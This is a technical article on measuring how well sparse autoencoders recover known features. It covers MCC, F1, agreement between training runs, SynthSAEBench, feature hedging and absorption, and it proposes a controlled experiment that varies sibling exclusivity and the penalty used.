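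MCC does not measure when a latent fires. Precision is the share of a latent's firings where its feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent fires. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). Suppose 100 of 1,000 animal tokens name no species. An absorbed "animal" latent fires only on those 100, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18.

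These scores depend on which feature each latent is supposed to detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the feature whose direction is closest to its atom. The absorbed dog atom has a cosine of 0.8 with "animal" and 0.6 with "dog", so its latent would count as an animal detector with low recall, although it detects dogs perfectly. They also report uniqueness, the number of different features matched to latents divided by the number of latents. Here all four atoms are closest to "animal", so uniqueness is 0.25.

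### Agreement between runs

When the true features are unknown, researchers can instead compute the matched cosine similarity between dictionaries from separate training runs. Nelson and colleagues also compare the codes by matching the atoms, then dividing the number of latents active in both codes by the number active in either. Using Pythia-160M with 40 active latents per token, they show that error and agreement can move in opposite directions.

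| SAE | Error | Dictionary agreement | Code agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 40 largest coefficients | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Also allows negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also penalizes overlap between atoms | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also computes the code in five steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

A code agreement of 0.398 means two runs share about 23 of the 40 active latents on a typical token. The SAE with the lowest error has the lowest agreement between runs. On synthetic data with 4,096 independently drawn atoms, the same five-step design had a dictionary agreement of 0.999, so success on simple synthetic data may not carry over to a language model.

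Higher agreement did not improve results on tests with labelled concepts. When Nelson and colleagues allowed negative coefficients, accuracy at detecting concepts went from 0.909 to 0.906. The score for removing an unwanted concept from a classifier fell from 0.381 to 0.330, though they note that this test may favour SAEs in which zero means a concept is absent.

Song and colleagues argue that agreement between runs is a useful proxy for recovery of the true features, though in their experiments agreement was usually lower than recovery. With twice as many latents as features, their SAEs scored 0.95 for recovery but only 0.77 for agreement, because different runs could learn different atoms for the same feature. With a tenth as many latents as features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60.

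But SAEs can also agree with each other more than they match the true dictionary. In a toy experiment by Wang and colleagues, ordinary SAEs scored 0.572 for agreement with each other and only 0.479 for recovery of the true dictionary. Training SAEs to learn their latents in a fixed order raised agreement to 0.664 and recovery to 0.814, so agreement improved much less than recovery did.

Agreement between runs is especially weak evidence that a penalty improved feature recovery, because the penalty can lead every run to the same wrong dictionary. Runs that all absorb "animal" agree perfectly, but their MCC stays at 0.70. A one-per-group rule also allows fewer dictionaries, so it could raise agreement even if the siblings weren't exclusive.

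Any comparison of agreement should also account for how often features fire. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. Child features fire less often than their parents, so agreement on children may be low because there are too few examples, not because the penalty failed.

### SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is large enough for a realistic test and has known features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. The other 5,504 features have no parent or children.

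The generator first draws which features fire, with weak correlations between them. It then applies the rules described earlier, switching off children whose parent is off and keeping one at random when several siblings remain. Finally, it multiplies each child's strength by its parent's strength relative to the parent's average.

The random choice doesn't depend on strength, so it can select a weak sibling over a strong one. The siblings that aren't selected contribute nothing to the activation, so the data may be cleaner than a real network's activations.

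When several siblings are drawn together, the generator keeps one at random and removes the rest. This would make siblings rarer than intended, so the generator draws them more often. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of activations and each of its four children should fire on 1%, which is 10% of the parent's activations. The generator raises each child's chance of being drawn to 13% when the parent is on. After the random choice, each child fires on about 10.7% of the parent's activations, slightly more than intended.

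Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations each, with L0 between 15 and 45 (the true value is about 34). Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while supervised linear probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

The gap between SAEs and probes is real but not perfectly measured. Each probe had its own tuned threshold, whereas a latent counted as firing at any value above zero. The SAE score also averages over latents, and several latents may match the same feature, so the SAE and probe averages may cover different features.

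Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed more of the variance but recovered the features less well, because they exploited accidental overlap between directions. An exclusive lasso that computes codes with an iterative loop could have the same problem, so better reconstruction would not be evidence of better features.

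Every SAE in these comparisons was trained on data with exclusive siblings. The experiments in the appendices vary the strength and structure of the correlations, how often features fire, how much their firing strength varies and how deep the trees are, but none removes exclusivity. The benchmark results therefore can't show whether exclusivity made the features easier or harder to recover. They also don't test the exclusive lasso, because none of the SAEs has a sibling rule.

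### Distortions from negative correlation

Exclusive siblings are negatively correlated, and negative correlation can distort atoms even without an exclusive penalty. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with an SAE that has one latent for two perpendicular features, A and B. Ideally the latent would learn only A, but it mixes in some of B when that reduces the reconstruction error, an effect the paper calls hedging.

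The direction of the mixing follows from a short calculation. Suppose the latent fires exactly when A is present, and both features have a strength of 1. The decoder bias then includes the average amount of B on tokens without A. The latent's atom includes the average amount of B on tokens with A, minus the amount already in the bias.

| Relation of B to A | Chance of B with A | Chance of B without A | Amount of B in A's atom |
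|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B is a child of A | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on the first four cases, and the mixing had the predicted sign in each. A stronger l1 penalty removed the positive mixing between merely correlated features, because that mixing made the latent fire on extra tokens. The penalty did not remove the negative mixing, which never makes the latent fire more often. The SAE learned both correlated features correctly when it had a latent for each feature.

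A species feature is so rare that the decoder bias would contain almost none of it. But the parent latent can act as a bias for animal tokens. Suppose dog, cat and horse are equally common, all strengths are 1, and the SAE has latents only for "animal" and "dog". If these fire on the right tokens with a coefficient of 1, the atoms with the lowest error point along

animal: p + 0.5·r_cat + 0.5·r_horse

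dog: r_dog − 0.5·r_cat − 0.5·r_horse

This halves the error compared with the true atoms p and r_dog, but the dog atom's cosine with r_dog is only 0.82. The dog atom also points away from cat and horse. Reconstruction error alone produces this pattern when some siblings have no latent, so the pattern does not show that an exclusive penalty made the SAE learn that these species exclude each other.

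An SAE with enough latents can have the same problem if its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features, with two active on average, and made the first negatively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and the atoms for the other four features each took on a negative component of the first feature.

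An exclusive lasso without an l1 term keeps nearly every group slightly active, so its L0 may be much higher than that of the l1 SAE it is compared with. If the l1 SAE's L0 is too low, the exclusive lasso could recover better features simply because more latents are active, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the penalty. This is a practical concern because *Sparse but Wrong* reports that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, while its tests on Gemma-2-2B suggest that the right L0 is about 200.

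The tests use the average absolute cosine between all pairs of atoms. Mixed atoms share components, which raises this average. In the toy data, it was lowest at the true L0. On language models, it rose sharply when L0 was too low but often stayed nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend it mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong.

This average would barely change if a problem affected only siblings. With SynthSAEBench's trees, only about 16,000 of the 134 million feature pairs are siblings. If every sibling pair had a cosine of 0.64, as in the absorbed animal example, the overall average would rise by less than 0.0001. A researcher should average the signed cosines within sibling groups instead. Positive values suggest that siblings have absorbed their parent, while negative values suggest hedging, or that the parent atom contains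 the average of its children.

Hedging can also make the parent latent look better than it is. Absorption makes the encoder subtract child directions from the parent latent, while hedging makes it add them. Chanin and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on one parent and three children, and found that the two errors nearly cancelled when the loss on the parent alone had a weight of 0.25. A penalty that reduced only one of these errors could leave more of the other uncancelled and make the parent latent worse.

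### The missing comparison

A controlled test needs to vary the data and the penalty separately. None of the studies covered here has done this, though the SynthSAEBench generator already has most of the necessary settings.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Siblings | Mutually exclusive, or independent when the parent is on |
| Child strength | Tied to parent strength, or independent of it |
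| Method | l1, group lasso, exclusive lasso with an l1 term, hard top-1 rule |
| Groups | Correct, or shuffled across families |
| L0 | Below, at and above the true value |

The SAEs should all have the same number of latents. At first, that number should equal the number of true features, which rules out hedging caused by too few latents. A smaller generator with about 4,096 features would allow this at the benchmark's usual SAE size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already adjust the l1 weight during training to reach a chosen L0, and the same method could control the other penalties and the top-1 rule's cutoff.

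Switching exclusivity off must not change how often features fire, so the extra draws that compensate for removed siblings have to stop too, and the researcher should check the resulting rates. Siblings also have to fire often enough for exclusivity to matter. If four independent children each fire on 10% of the parent's activations, two or more fire together on only about 5% of those activations. At 20% each, this rises to about 18%.

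Correct groups are hard to define at the start of ordinary training because the latents have no meaning yet, so any four of them are as good a group as any other. The researcher can start each latent near a true feature and group the latents accordingly, which tests whether a penalty preserves the right dictionary. To test whether training can find that dictionary, the researcher can instead train briefly without groups, match the latents to features and then form the groups. Shuffling the groups' members keeps the group sizes but mixes the families, much as Zhang and colleagues shuffled word families in *HiPACE*.

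The exclusive lasso needs one more control, in which every latent has its own group. The penalty is then the sum of squared coefficients, with no competition between latents. In the earlier calculations, the exclusive lasso's resistance to full absorption came from the squared terms, which this control keeps. Shuffled groups should give nearly the same resistance, because with 4,096 latents, 34 of them active, and random groups of four, an active latent shares its group with another active one only about 2% of the time.

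In SynthSAEBench, tying child strength to parent strength still leaves some variation in their ratio, which helps identify the parent. This is because each child also has its own random strength, which typically varies by about a tenth of its average. A stricter test would also hold that strength constant and remove activations where the parent fires alone.

Parent and child directions need separate scores because a single MCC would combine absorption with mixing between siblings, and the many children would outweigh the few parents. For each parent, the researcher should report its atom's cosine with the true direction and its recall on activations where a child is also active. For each child, the researcher should report how much of the atom lies along the child's own direction, along the parent's and along its siblings'.

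The results would then distinguish several explanations:

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The exclusive lasso beats l1 only with correct groups and exclusive data | Competition helps when siblings really exclude each other |
| It beats l1 equally with correct, shuffled and single-latent groups | The squares help, and competition adds nothing |
| It beats l1 with correct groups on both kinds of data | Knowing the families helps, whether or not siblings are exclusive |
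| The group lasso matches it with correct groups | Grouping helps, but competition is unnecessary |
| Every method improves equally on exclusive data | Exclusive data are easier, whatever the penalty |
| The top-1 rule wins on exclusive data and loses on the rest | The rule helps when it is true and deletes real features when it is false |
| Parent directions improve only with untied strengths | The changing ratio is needed to identify the parent |
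| F1 improves but the atoms do not | The encoder detects features better with the same dictionary |

The first result to examine is how much larger the exclusive lasso's advantage over l1 is when features are mutually exclusive than when they are not. Comparing the penalties only on exclusive data would mix the effect of exclusivity with every other difference between them.

The comparison covers eight combinations of method and grouping, including the single-latent control. With four kinds of data, three values of L0 and five random seeds, it needs 480 SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 15 to 20 minutes of training per SAE on one Nvidia H100 chip, so training all 480 would take roughly 120 to 160 hours on one chip, plus time for tuning.

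The training schedule should be the same for every method. In *Sparse but Wrong*, SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to the correct value of 11 learned the right features, while those whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many wrong features at the end. A penalty that is too strong early in training could do similar lasting damage, which would look like a fault of exclusivity.
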